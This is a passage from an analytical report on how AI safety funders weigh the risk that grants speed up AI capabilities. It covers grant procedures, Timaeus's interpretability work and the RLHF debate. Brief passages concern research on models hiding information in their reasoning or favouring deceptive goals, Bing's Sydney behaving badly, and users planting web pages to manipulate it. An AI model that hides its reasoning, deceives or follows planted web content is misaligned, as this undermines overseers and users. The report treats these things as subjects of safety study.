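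Habryka did not mention c when he explained the grants closest to learning theory. He recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of learning and alignment. He had not engaged much with its technical core, so he relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. He expected the work mainly to expose confusions in how researchers think about machine intelligence. He also recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner to study how trained systems acquire and represent their goals. He disagreed with the direction of that research but supported it because Turner's work had been better than he expected. For both grants, Habryka was estimating s. He may have considered c and thought it too small to mention, but a manager who relies on references to judge a theory's quality would also find it hard to judge who else could use it.

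Managers sometimes put numbers on a grant's side effects. Parikh treated a $72,827 workshop for alignment researchers and Japanese AI specialists as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he doubted that the figure was reliable. He was uneasy about giving more influence to the host, an AI safety company called Conjecture. He also noted that an organisation with flexible funds can submit its most attractive project and spend the money it saves on something else. This problem affects any screen for capabilities research, because a grant for an organisation's safe work can free up money for its capabilities work.

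All these explanations are for approved grants, so they can't show whether capabilities risk led to refusals. Another 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked not to have public reports. One manager said some applicants wanted privacy because their work involved dangerous information, but they were a small minority.

### Written limits and the successor fund

The fund's scope was broad. An old description on Manifund, a funding platform, lists research on existential risks and technical work towards "robust and beneficial" AI among the work it had supported. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a related fund that shared some of its people, came closer to having a written rule. Its listed staff included Habryka and a researcher from ARC Evals. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of serious harm and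 is particularly concerned about work that may lead to "significantly faster AI progress". It used the same −5 to +5 scale and expected to set its threshold between 2.5 and 3.

Applicants can learn from this what the managers fear, but they have to guess how large a speedup counts as significant. A modest study of learning rates would probably pass. It is harder to predict how the managers would judge a more ambitious theory, because the ARM Fund also favours projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. A theory with a 10% chance of explaining how networks learn fits that description, but if it succeeded, it could also speed up AI progress.

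Parikh gave several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers had other work they thought more valuable, and unusual grants had created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He had begun to take those risks into account when choosing what to consider. The fund had therefore been screening out some proposals for reasons unrelated to their effect on AI, as Zhang had also mentioned in 2023.

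EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Lowe Lundin leads its full-time team, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund supports technical safety research and policy work, mostly through grants of $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). Its scope excludes biosecurity and nuclear work unconnected with AI, but has no equivalent exclusion for capabilities research. The team plans to publish quarterly reports explaining representative grants, the first before the end of 2026, and could use them to discuss capabilities risk.

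EA Funds' *Long-Term Future* confirms that the old fund no longer takes applications or donations. About $0.9 million of its remaining money goes to the successor, and the old managers will direct the other $2.8 million or so. Giving What We Can, which passes donors' money to such funds, expects them to allocate it in a final round in late 2026. They will distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. The platform uses the S-process, in which donors choose whose judgment to follow instead of relying on an average.

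## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its recommenders' views

The S-process, which Lightcone Commons has adopted, began at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together, according to the fund's short guide, *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because recommenders and funders use an app that shows which grants their current opinions would produce. Each recommender in effect spends a share of the money.

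### Getting into a round

An organisation can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund at any time. Its application automatically includes a request for a *speculation grant*, an early payment from a "speculator". Each speculator has a budget for these grants, and the fund later adjusts that budget through a system of "impact futures". An applicant that receives a speculation grant within two weeks of a round's deadline is guaranteed consideration. A recommender can also add an application without a speculation grant, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

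Speculators therefore do most of the first screening. In its call for the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) told them to review applications as normal and support organisations they considered valuable. Its guidance to them doesn't mention capabilities research. A group that wants to study scaling laws needs to convince only one speculator, and other speculators who think the work is dangerous have no stated way to keep it out of the round.

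If a speculation grant is larger than the round's recommendation, the organisation also keeps the larger sum. In 2025, speculators awarded the Center for AI Safety $433,911 before the round recommended $289,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Such excess payments came to about $590,000 across the round.

### Valuing an application

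Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but they choose which ones to evaluate properly. For each of those, they estimate how much good an extra dollar would do. A recommender from the second round of 2021, when six people directed $9.6 million, later published a long account of how this worked. The app had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curve between the two. With a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

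u(x) = u₀(1 − x/M)

where u₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the applicant has already been allocated by all recommenders, and M is the amount at which more money becomes useless. Recommenders could also value an imaginary organisation called "hold", which kept money for later rounds.

The recommenders then met to discuss their disagreements. They chose topics by approval voting, in which each person can support as many topics as they like. The app highlighted applicants on whom they differed. The 2021 group held three main meetings and an optional extra one. Recommenders could revise their valuations until the end of the last meeting.

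The algorithm turns the valuations into grants by having the recommenders take turns spending (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023, results for the second round). On each turn, it gives a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant that the recommender currently values most. The applicant's x then rises, so every recommender values its next dollar less, and the next recommender takes a turn.

The funder controls how much each recommender can spend. Tallinn, the sole funder in 2025, set similar curves for the value of deferring to each recommender. His choices probably explain much of the difference between the amount the fund expected each group to direct and the amount the group actually directed.

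| Group | Recommenders | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommendations | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | No estimate | $3.58 million | No estimate |

The Freedom Track is for work on liberty and the dangers of concentrated authority, and the Fairness Track is for work on discrimination, monopoly and access to AI, but recommenders in every track can fund any eligible applicant. In 2025, Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of about $4.7 million each, and Fairness Track recommenders an average of $0.6 million. The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant that averages everyone's valuations, giving each person equal influence.

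For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each. It estimated a total of $20–40 million for all the 2026 rounds. The fund has since listed many 2026 awards under both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures.

### One strong objector

Suppose that five reviewers score a scaling study 4, 4, 3, 3 and −5. The fifth thinks it would mainly help companies train stronger models. The average is

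(4 + 4 + 3 + 3 − 5)/5 = 1.8

so a fund that required an average of 2.5 would reject the study, although four of its five reviewers wanted it.

Now suppose each reviewer directs $200,000 through the S-process. The study could use up to $100,000, so M is $100,000, and each supporter's score is the value they put on the first dollar. For simplicity, assume that each supporter always values the next dollar to other applicants at 2. Those who gave the study a 3 will contribute until it has about $33,000, when they value its next dollar at 3(1 − 0.33), or about 2. Those who gave it a 4 will continue until it has $50,000. The two who gave a 4 end up contributing about $16,700 each, and the two who gave a 3 contribute about $8,300 each.

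The only effect of the −5 is that the objector allocates nothing to the study, and a score of 0 would have done the same. Even if the funder put the objector in charge of 90% of the $1 million and divided the rest equally among the other four recommenders, they would have $25,000 each, and the study would still get its $50,000.

The study would also get $50,000 if only one reviewer had given it a 4 and everyone else had given it a 0, as long as that reviewer had enough money to spend. The fund intends this, and says that the S-process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. A supporter still has to prefer the study to other uses of the money. If both keen reviewers knew of applicants worth 5 per dollar and could spend their whole budgets on those applicants, neither would fund the study.

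Under the same arithmetic, applicants benefit from making a case for a larger budget. If the reviewers believed that the study could use $200,000, the two most enthusiastic would support it up to $100,000. The 2021 recommender saw this effect and advised applicants to ask for plenty of money. A credible plan to use more computing power could therefore increase a scaling study's grant, even though the extra power might also make the results more useful to developers.

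### How far the average matters

The Synthetic Mean Recommender could give the objector more influence, but its effect depends on whether recommenders can enter negative values. The 2021 recommender proposed allowing negative values to represent harm, which suggests that the app didn't support them then. If the lowest entry is zero, the average in the example is 2.8 instead of 1.8, and the study passes the 2.5 threshold. The 2025 announcement doesn't say whether negative values count.

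In any case, the average directed only about a tenth of the 2025 money. Four of that year's recommendations show how differently support could be distributed:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
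| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Ovelle Bio | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |

FAR AI, a safety research group, received most of its support through the average, while AI Safety Camp, a training programme, depended entirely on the Freedom Track. Other recommenders who gave a group zero didn't necessarily dislike it. Once somebody else has funded a group generously, even a recommender who likes it may think the next dollar would be better spent elsewhere.

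### Who can stop a grant

Under the published procedure, a recommender can't veto a grant but can publicly disendorse it. The fund marks a disendorsed recommendation with one asterisk, or two if at least two recommenders object. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks in 2025 and still received a recommendation of $667,000, to which the synthetic mean contributed. Zig Zag Technology had one asterisk and a recommendation of $30,000. The fund didn't publish the reasons for the objections, so neither case shows how recommenders treat capabilities risk.

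The 2021 group at first had a different rule, under which a single recommender could keep a grant off the public list, though the organisation would still get the money. The recommender who described the round worried that anyone who left a grant on the list would seem to endorse it. The group voted unanimously to give up this right, partly for transparency. Recommenders could also issue an ultimatum in an extreme case, but none did, and it is unclear from the account whether one would have worked.

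Persuading other recommenders had more effect. Several organisations that had early support in 2021 ended up without money after other recommenders argued that they would do harm. To block the grant entirely in the invented example, the objector would have to convince both reviewers who gave a 4 and the two who gave a 3. If only those who gave a 4 changed their minds, the study would still get about $33,000.

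The funder has much more power than a recommender. According to the short guide, funders "always have final say" over whether to follow the recommendations. They can also pay for projects that the process didn't support. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round ended, and the S-process then recommended only $223,000. He could also have refused to pay for a project he thought dangerous. When there are two funders, as for many of the 2026 awards, one funder's refusal may matter less because the other could still pay.

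### What Tallinn's preferences do instead of a rule

The eligibility rules for the 2025 and 2026 rounds cover matters such as deadlines, legal status and the applicant's country. They don't exclude capabilities research or large training runs, or require applicants to support slowing AI development. Tallinn's philanthropic priorities accompany the calls, but the fund introduces them as "areas of consideration for funding", so they are guidance for recommenders and applicants. In 2021 the recommenders' task was to promote long-term survival and flourishing as the funders, mostly Tallinn, would understand it, and they could ask him what he meant.

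*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. His awards show that he is willing to support slowing AI. In 2026 PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, received recommendations of almost $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz together. Tallinn has also said that his main constraint when investing in AI companies is to avoid accelerating them, which is why he stays a small investor. That is a personal limit on investing, and recommenders don't have to apply it to research grants.

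When the fund announced its 2026 round on human self-enhancement, it warned that careless development could let AI replace humanity, and proposed enhancing human intelligence as another way for people to keep pace. The round funds an alternative to faster AI, but it doesn't help a recommender judge whether a theory of training belongs in the main round.

The fund and its funders select the recommenders together, so Tallinn can also express his preferences through that choice. Appointing one cautious recommender does little to keep out a risky project, because any other recommender can still fund it. Everyone whom the funder allows to direct much money has to be cautious. By contrast, a funder who wanted to promote an unusual kind of safety research would need to appoint only one recommender who was enthusiastic about it.

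The grant terms make caution harder in one respect, because grantees must by default release their intellectual property openly, under licences that let others reuse it. The fund allows exceptions, such as for designs of tamper-evident components that would be less effective if they were public. A reviewer whose w is high enough to favour secrecy would have to seek an exception for a sensitive scaling law, but for a different reason than in the fund's example, since theّ concern would not be that publication makes the work less effective.

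Most awards are also for general support, so the problem that Parikh saw with flexible funds applies here too.

### How one group weighed capabilities risk

The account of the 2021 round is one of the few that describe this discussion. The recommenders debated whether scientific and economic progress might be bad because it could hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They agreed to treat progress as good in general, but to discount its value because of this worry. The exception was work that *differentially* affected AGI development, which everyone considered "quite bad".

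This is close to the idea of differential safety benefit, but the group had no formula for it. Proposals on training dynamics would have been hard to classify, even for a recommender who accepted the group's principle. A better theory of learning might count as ordinary scientific progress, which deserved a small discount, or as work that particularly helped people build AGI.

The recommender also found that worries about harm had the most influence when a project's expected benefit was modest, and that people accepted more risk from projects they considered important. Both findings are consistent with the net rule. But reviewers can only subtract harms they notice, and the 2021 group had little time to look for them. Usually one person spent a few hours on each investigation, and some organisations received six- or seven-figure grants after very little research. Reviewers would have noticed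 an obvious plan to train a stronger model more easily than a theorem whose commercial use might appear years later.

The same recommender linked the S-process to the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the group may do something harmful that most of its members would have avoided. If each recommender has a probability p of wrongly favouring a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n recommenders favours it is

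1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recommender independently has a 10% chance of liking a risky project, the chance that at least one does is 47% with six recommenders and 72% with twelve. The real chance of support should be lower because recommenders discuss their views and may prefer other projects. But adding people to the panel, as the Freedom and Fairness Tracks do, still gives a risky project more chances to find a supporter. It also helps a good project whose value only one reviewer in ten can recognise, such as a safety theory in unfamiliar mathematics.

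The 2021 recommender suggested making negative valuations visible to everyone and letting each person decide how much to defer to them. An enthusiast could still fund the scaling study after seeing the −5. The funder would also know, before making the final adjustments, that one recommender thought the study was harmful and hadn't just preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

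## What the grant record shows

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations but not the valuations behind them, and most other funders also say little about why they chose a project. But their grant lists show that they have funded a good deal of research on how networks learn. The largest recipient acknowledged a capabilities risk in its original proposal.

### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

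In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked for money on Manifund to spend six months testing developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. The developmental approach is to watch the network's internal structure form during training, using singular learning theory to look for abrupt changes. The team planned to look for such changes in models whose structure researchers already partly understood, and check whether they matched that structure.

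Manifund asked applicants how their project could be actively harmful, a question missing from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Alignment Project's first form. The team answered that the research could inadvertently accelerate capabilities, but declined to say publicly how. They thought the risk was "quite low for the next year" and were less confident about the longer term. They therefore requested funding for a fellowship to assess the risk, and promised a confidential assessment as one of the project's goals.

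The project raised $144,650. Almost all of it came from four "regrantors", people to whom Manifund gives a budget for projects of their choice. The main funder was Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland and so knew more about him than a stranger could learn from the proposal (Richardson 2025, *What makes a good "regrant"?*). Another of the four, Ryan Kidd, lists work with "a good safety/capabilities trade-off" among his priorities as a regrantor (Kidd's Manifund profile). Each regrantor decides alone, so a sceptical one could not have blocked the grant.

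Hubinger and Kidd also commented publicly on the proposal, which according to Manifund (2025) probably helped the team, by then called Timaeus, raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson, who works for Manifund, liked the grant because he thought the team was good and the idea was new, well planned and would matter a lot if true. He did not discuss the capabilities risk that the team had raised. He also counted the talks Timaeus gave at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as a success. That is reasonable if the aim is to make AI companies' models safer, but these companies are also the ones that could put a discovery about training to commercial use soonest.

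Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding without Manifund's grant, and that the grant let it start several months sooner. If he is right, the grant also brought forward any effect of Timaeus's work on capabilities by a matter of months.

### Other awards

The table lists Timaeus's main awards alongside other grants for related research.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
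|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous PhD student | Long-Term Future Fund | $63,259 | April 2022 | Inductive biases that make networks easier to interpret |
| Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin | Long-Term Future Fund | $125,000 | May 2022 | Origins of modularity in neural networks |
| Bushnaq and a colleague | Long-Term Future Fund | $72,560 | January 2023 | Formal definitions of modularity |
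| Liam Carroll | Long-Term Future Fund | $8,000 | February 2023 | Posts explaining singular learning theory to computer scientists |
| Hoogland's team | Manifund | $144,650 | August 2023 | Testing developmental interpretability |
| Timaeus | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | Late 2023 | General support |
| Organisers of a summit on singular learning theory | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | Late 2023 | General support |
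| "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" | Lightspeed Grants | $50,900 | Late 2023 | None given beyond the title |
| Harvard University | NSF | Not given separately | 2023 | Theoretical assurances for generative AI |
| Timaeus | Manifund | $80,680 | 2024–2025 | Four follow-up projects |
| Timaeus | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Probably early 2025 | Operating expenses |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million | 2026 | Theoretical and experimental alignment research |

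Bergal and colleagues list the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, most of which paid for a few months of one or two people's time. A modular network develops separate parts with separate jobs, which would make it easier to understand. None of these four grants has a published explanation longer than a line.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that no recommender publicly disendorsed any grant in the round that supported Timaeus. This is weak evidence that nobody was worried, because a recommender could have thought the work slightly harmful without wanting to say so in public.

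NSF describes the Harvard award, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety", as research on deployment, though the title sounds like learning theory. The award is therefore poor evidence that the programme would have paid for a study of training dynamics.

The Alignment Project is more likely to have done so, because its agenda explicitly includes learning theory. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards, to projects in eight countries, in February 2026. The optimiser grant discussed earlier, which includes a test of faster training, is the clearest example of learning research among them. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money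 would not influence which projects the institute selected. But OpenAI could still benefit from a published result about training.

In his latest report on Manifund, Hoogland says the AI Security Institute also directly funded a Timaeus paper that connects singular learning theory with the compressibility of networks. A good measure of a network's complexity might help safety researchers tell whether a model has memorised a test or learned to generalise. Developers would also like to know how far a model can shrink, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

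Research on scaling is harder to identify from grant titles. Open Philanthropy's database lists $4,132,488 in general support for Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI systems and the resources behind them, and $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2026 the funder's staff recommended another $68 million for Epoch over three years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of this money probably supports measuring and forecasting AI progress, not finding cheaper ways to train models. But recipients of general support choose their own projects, so the grants don't show what the funder thinks of any particular scaling study.

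### From $144,650 to $160 million

Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Other founders come from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Resolution plans to work on several kinds of theory at once, including singular learning theory, and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million at first and $52 million more if hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far.

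The research has changed along with the budget. The 2023 project was mainly meant to find out whether abrupt changes in training occur and matter. Resolution now hopes that singular learning theory will identify the "knobs", the points in training where an intervention would change a model's behaviour most. This should raise the safety benefit, since a team that knows when a bad tendency forms could try to prevent it. It could also raise the capabilities externality, because a company could use the same points to train in a skill.

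Resolution's plans to automate research carry a separate risk. It wants to collect examples of experts judging which problems are worth pursuing, so that AI models can learn to make such judgments. A company trying to automate its own AI research would also find this data useful. Resolution says it won't do large training runs, which rules out one direct way of advancing capabilities but doesn't reduce the risk from the data.

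The team's 2023 assurance covered a single year, and Coefficient Giving made its grant well into the later period, about which the team had said it was less confident. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving discussed capabilities risk when announcing the grant. Staff may have examined the risk carefully in the six weeks between the first conversation and the confirmation, or may have judged it small compared with the benefit.

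### What awards cannot show

The grant record is good evidence that safety funders have no general ban on this field. It can't show how often they reject proposals over capabilities concerns, because they rarely publish rejections.

Two funders could publish identical lists of grants even if they rejected proposals for different reasons. Suppose each receives 50 proposals on learning theory and funds ten. One rejects 30 because they might speed up AI development and ten because they are weak, while the other rejects all 40 because they are weak. Coefficient Giving also says it will keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones, so its rejection of a strong proposal wouldn't show that staff thought the proposal dangerous.

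Manifund is a partial exception because it leaves unfunded proposals on its site. *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*, a proposal by Ruthenis, raised no money there. The only comment on its page begins by praising him. The regrantors who passed over the proposal may have had different reasons, and some may never have read it.

The proposals that raise the most concern about advancing capabilities are also the least likely to appear on a public grant site. Manifund publishes all its grant information and recommends that people with projects unsuited to publication apply to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some researchers may never write a proposal because they expect a refusal.

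### Three invented proposals

Because the awards leave much about screening unclear, another way to compare funders is to apply each one's published rules to the three invented proposals below.

1. A team wants to detect the stage of training at which a model begins to hide information in its written reasoning. It will monitor a complexity measure from singular learning theory in language models of several sizes, and publish the method.
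2. A team wants a scaling law for data mixtures, to predict the best proportions of code, books and web pages for training a model. It will measure only loss and cost. Its safety argument is that cheaper training would let safety researchers run more experiments.
3. A team wants a theory of when training favours a model with deceptive goals over an honest one that scores equally well. It will test the theory on small networks and then on language models.

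The second project's commercial value is easy to estimate from the scaling formula given earlier, in which the term B/D^β is the part of the loss that falls as the amount of text D grows. If β is 0.30 and a better mixture lowers B by 5%, a developer needs only 0.95^(1/0.30), or about 84%, as much text to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. Training cost is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so the developer saves about 16% on training.

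The table gives interpretations of the published texts and procedures, not decisions by any funder. "In scope" means that reviewers could consider the proposal, not that they would fund it. "Unsettled" means that the answer can't be determined from the text. Several of these programmes have closed, so some interpretations are historical.

| Funder | 1. Detecting hidden reasoning | 2. Cheaper data mixtures | 3. Theory of deceptive goals |
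|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (2025 call) | In scope: a starred area suggests tracking when encoded reasoning starts | Unsettled: scaling laws have no heading, but staff could fund work outside the list | In scope: the inductive-bias area covers scheming, provided the claims hold for real networks |
| Alignment Project | In scope: the agenda asks whether complexity measures can predict changes in honesty | Unsettled: the agenda covers scaling laws and training data, but reviewers must find the project relevant to alignment | In scope: the agenda asks which training choices favour deceptive behaviour |
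| NSF | Unsettled: applicants must address the safety of a whole system, and an alarm may not be enough | Excluded: the study has no separate focus on safety | Unsettled: the theory must lead to a safety property that applicants can validate on a system |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Unsettled: the managers' average score decides | Unsettled: managers promised to refuse work they believed net harmful, but a majority could think this project beneficial | Unsettled: the managers' average score decides |
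| ARM Fund | Unsettled: the managers judge whether serious harm is likely enough | Unsettled: a 16% saving may or may not count as "significantly faster AI progress" | Unsettled: the managers judge whether serious harm is likely enough |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Unsettled: one keen recommender with enough money can support it | Unsettled: the same procedure applies, though the funder can refuse | Unsettled: one keen recommender with enough money can support it |

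ARIA is missing because its cancelled call offered one large grant to build a whole institution, which none of these teams is proposing to do.

Of the 18 cells, 13 are unsettled, four show a proposal in scope, and only one shows a proposal clearly excluded. Coefficient Giving's call and the Alignment Project's agenda favour the first and third proposals because both documents name the safety problem each proposal addresses, while the second could qualify only under a more general heading.

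If the second team added an experiment to find out which mixtures teach a model facts useful for making biological weapons, the project would have a safety focus of its own. NSF's exclusion would then probably no longer apply, and reviewers at the Alignment Project would find it much easier to call the work relevant. But the scaling law and its 16% saving would not change.

The added experiment improves the project. If it raises the safety gain s from 0.1 to 0.6 while the capabilities gain c stays at 0.5, the net value V = s − w·c rises from −0.4 to 0.1 for a reviewer who sets w at 1. For a reviewer who sets w at 3, it rises from −1.4 to −0.9, so the project is still harmful on net. The second reviewer could be outvoted at the Long-Term Future Fund and bypassed at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the other funders, the reviewer would have to object on grounds that the published criteria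 don't mention or, at the ARM Fund, argue about the meaning of "significantly".

The first proposal could lead to the opposite mistake. A cautious reviewer might reject it because its warning signal might help a developer decide which training runs to continue. But if companies already have cheaper ways to choose between runs, the proposal would add almost nothing to capabilities, and rejecting it would deprive safety researchers of a useful signal. None of the published texts includes a method for checking this.

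### Checks after an award

Checks after an award matter more when the funder decides quickly. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and that it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Funders can keep some control by paying in stages. Coefficient Giving can reassess Resolution's work before paying the second stage of $52 million, but the announced conditions concern hiring and computing needs. A team could meet both while producing results that mainly help developers. The grant agreement may contain other, unpublished conditions.

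Limits on publication are another possible check. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly, "subject to dual-use review", meaning it will first consider whether others could misuse a result. Its founders have the expertise to do this well, but they also benefit from publishing, and they haven't said who will carry out the review or what kind of result would fail it. At the Alignment Project, any publication limits depend on the individual agreement, so outsiders can't compare them.

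Manifund's grantees report in public, so readers can compare their promises with their results. When Hoogland closed the first developmental interpretability project, he called it a major success because experiments in several settings had confirmed the main predictions. He reviewed each research goal and said which work remained unfinished, but he didn't mention the capability risk assessment. The team may have completed it and kept it confidential, as it had said it would, but he could have confirmed that the assessment existed without revealing its contents.

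He is similarly frank about the research in his report on the second project. Timaeus asked for $670,000, received $80,680, and did not complete all four planned studies. For instance, it never built its proposed detector for hidden flaws in models, though someone else later succeeded with a related method. This helps in judging the grant's counterfactual safety benefit, because it shows that at least one of the results would have arrived without the grant. There is no similar account of whether developers used any of the work.

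The Long-Term Future Fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants, and later reviews seem to have depended on the individual manager. The 2022–2023 payout report has two examples, neither about capabilities. Linchuan Zhang added notes on how his opinion of a $200,000 forecasting grant had changed since he recommended it, while Caleb Parikh reported that he had not yet reviewed the outcome of the Japanese workshop he had supported.

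Richardson's post about Manifund's grants is the nearest thing to a public review of capabilities externalities. He picked out three grants he admired and three he thought fitted the programme less well. One of the second three was $200,000 from the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner for Epoch to test a new AI benchmark. Richardson argued that companies increasingly improve models by rewarding them for correct answers, and that this requires good problems with checkable answers. A benchmark can supply such problems. The example of FrontierMath worried him. It is a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI had commissioned from Epoch, and OpenAI had sole access to all but a held-back portion of them.

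His argument applies to projects that can look harmless to a safety funder, since a benchmark measures capability without adding any. But Epoch had kept the details of the new benchmark confidential, so he couldn't tell whether it would help developers or who would own it. He also disliked the grant for other reasons, including its size and Epoch's access to other money. He described the post as low-confidence opinion, and Manifund's Austin Chen added that the staff weren't calling these grants bad in themselves. The post records one employee's doubts about a single grant and doesn't estimate the harm.

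Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) judges the Timaeus grant by a different standard, how much money Timaeus later raised. It treats the $143,000 from regrantors as an investment in a start-up and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme had spent in total. Later fundraising shows that other funders thought well of Timaeus, but Manifund also credits its regrantors' comments with helping Timaeus raise money, so the measure is partly circular. The figure would also have been just as high if the research had helped capabilities more than safety.

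None of the funders discussed here seems to have published a systematic review of how far its grants have advanced capabilities. Developmental interpretability would be a good place to start, because many of its papers are public and the team recorded its own forecast of the risk of advancing capabilities in 2023. A reviewer could search for training methods that cite those papers and ask developers whether they have used the results.

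## What funders and their critics dispute

Researchers have argued in unusual detail about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a past case of safety work with commercial uses. In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

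### Training on human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't easily make progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented a basic solution. Debate, for example, requires a model to learn from expensive human judgments, as RLHF does, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. He considered the harm small because safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, and because other people would have developed RLHF eventually. His very rough guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

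Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, thought the harm was much greater. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he believed RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He expected training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

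Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effect. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was only 2–5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. But Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka expected this money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. He also saw a small chance that the race would make an enormous difference, and he was especially worried about the number of companies joining it.

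The evidence on RLHF was poor. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen only modest differences between the two models, but their training data may also have differed. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". His argument depended on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages to manipulate it.

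Another critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong, argued that the early safety work achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that any harm must still be weighed against the benefit. This answers the critic well but is less effective against Habryka, who recalled that people defending RLHF before ChatGPT had told him the work probably wouldn't happen without them. Those defenders could hardly excuse its commercial effects later by saying that somebody else would have caused them.

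A reviewer who agreed with Christiano would assume that a grant for research on training dynamics had a small c, and would focus on whether the research addressed a real failure, such as a model with hidden goals. The reviewer might still tell the team to wait if their theory of training would become useful for safety only in models they can't afford to study. Christiano saw a similar problem in his own work. He thought the most convincing argument against his impact was that the follow-up work he had hoped for, including debate, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

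A reviewer who agreed with Habryka would ask whether the project might remove a commercial bottleneck, for example by letting companies predict which training runs will produce dependable agents. The argument that companies were neglecting the subject would not be enough to satisfy the reviewer. Habryka recalled, though not with certainty, that Christiano had once made this argument about RLHF, saying that capabilities researchers would already be working on it if it mattered commercially.

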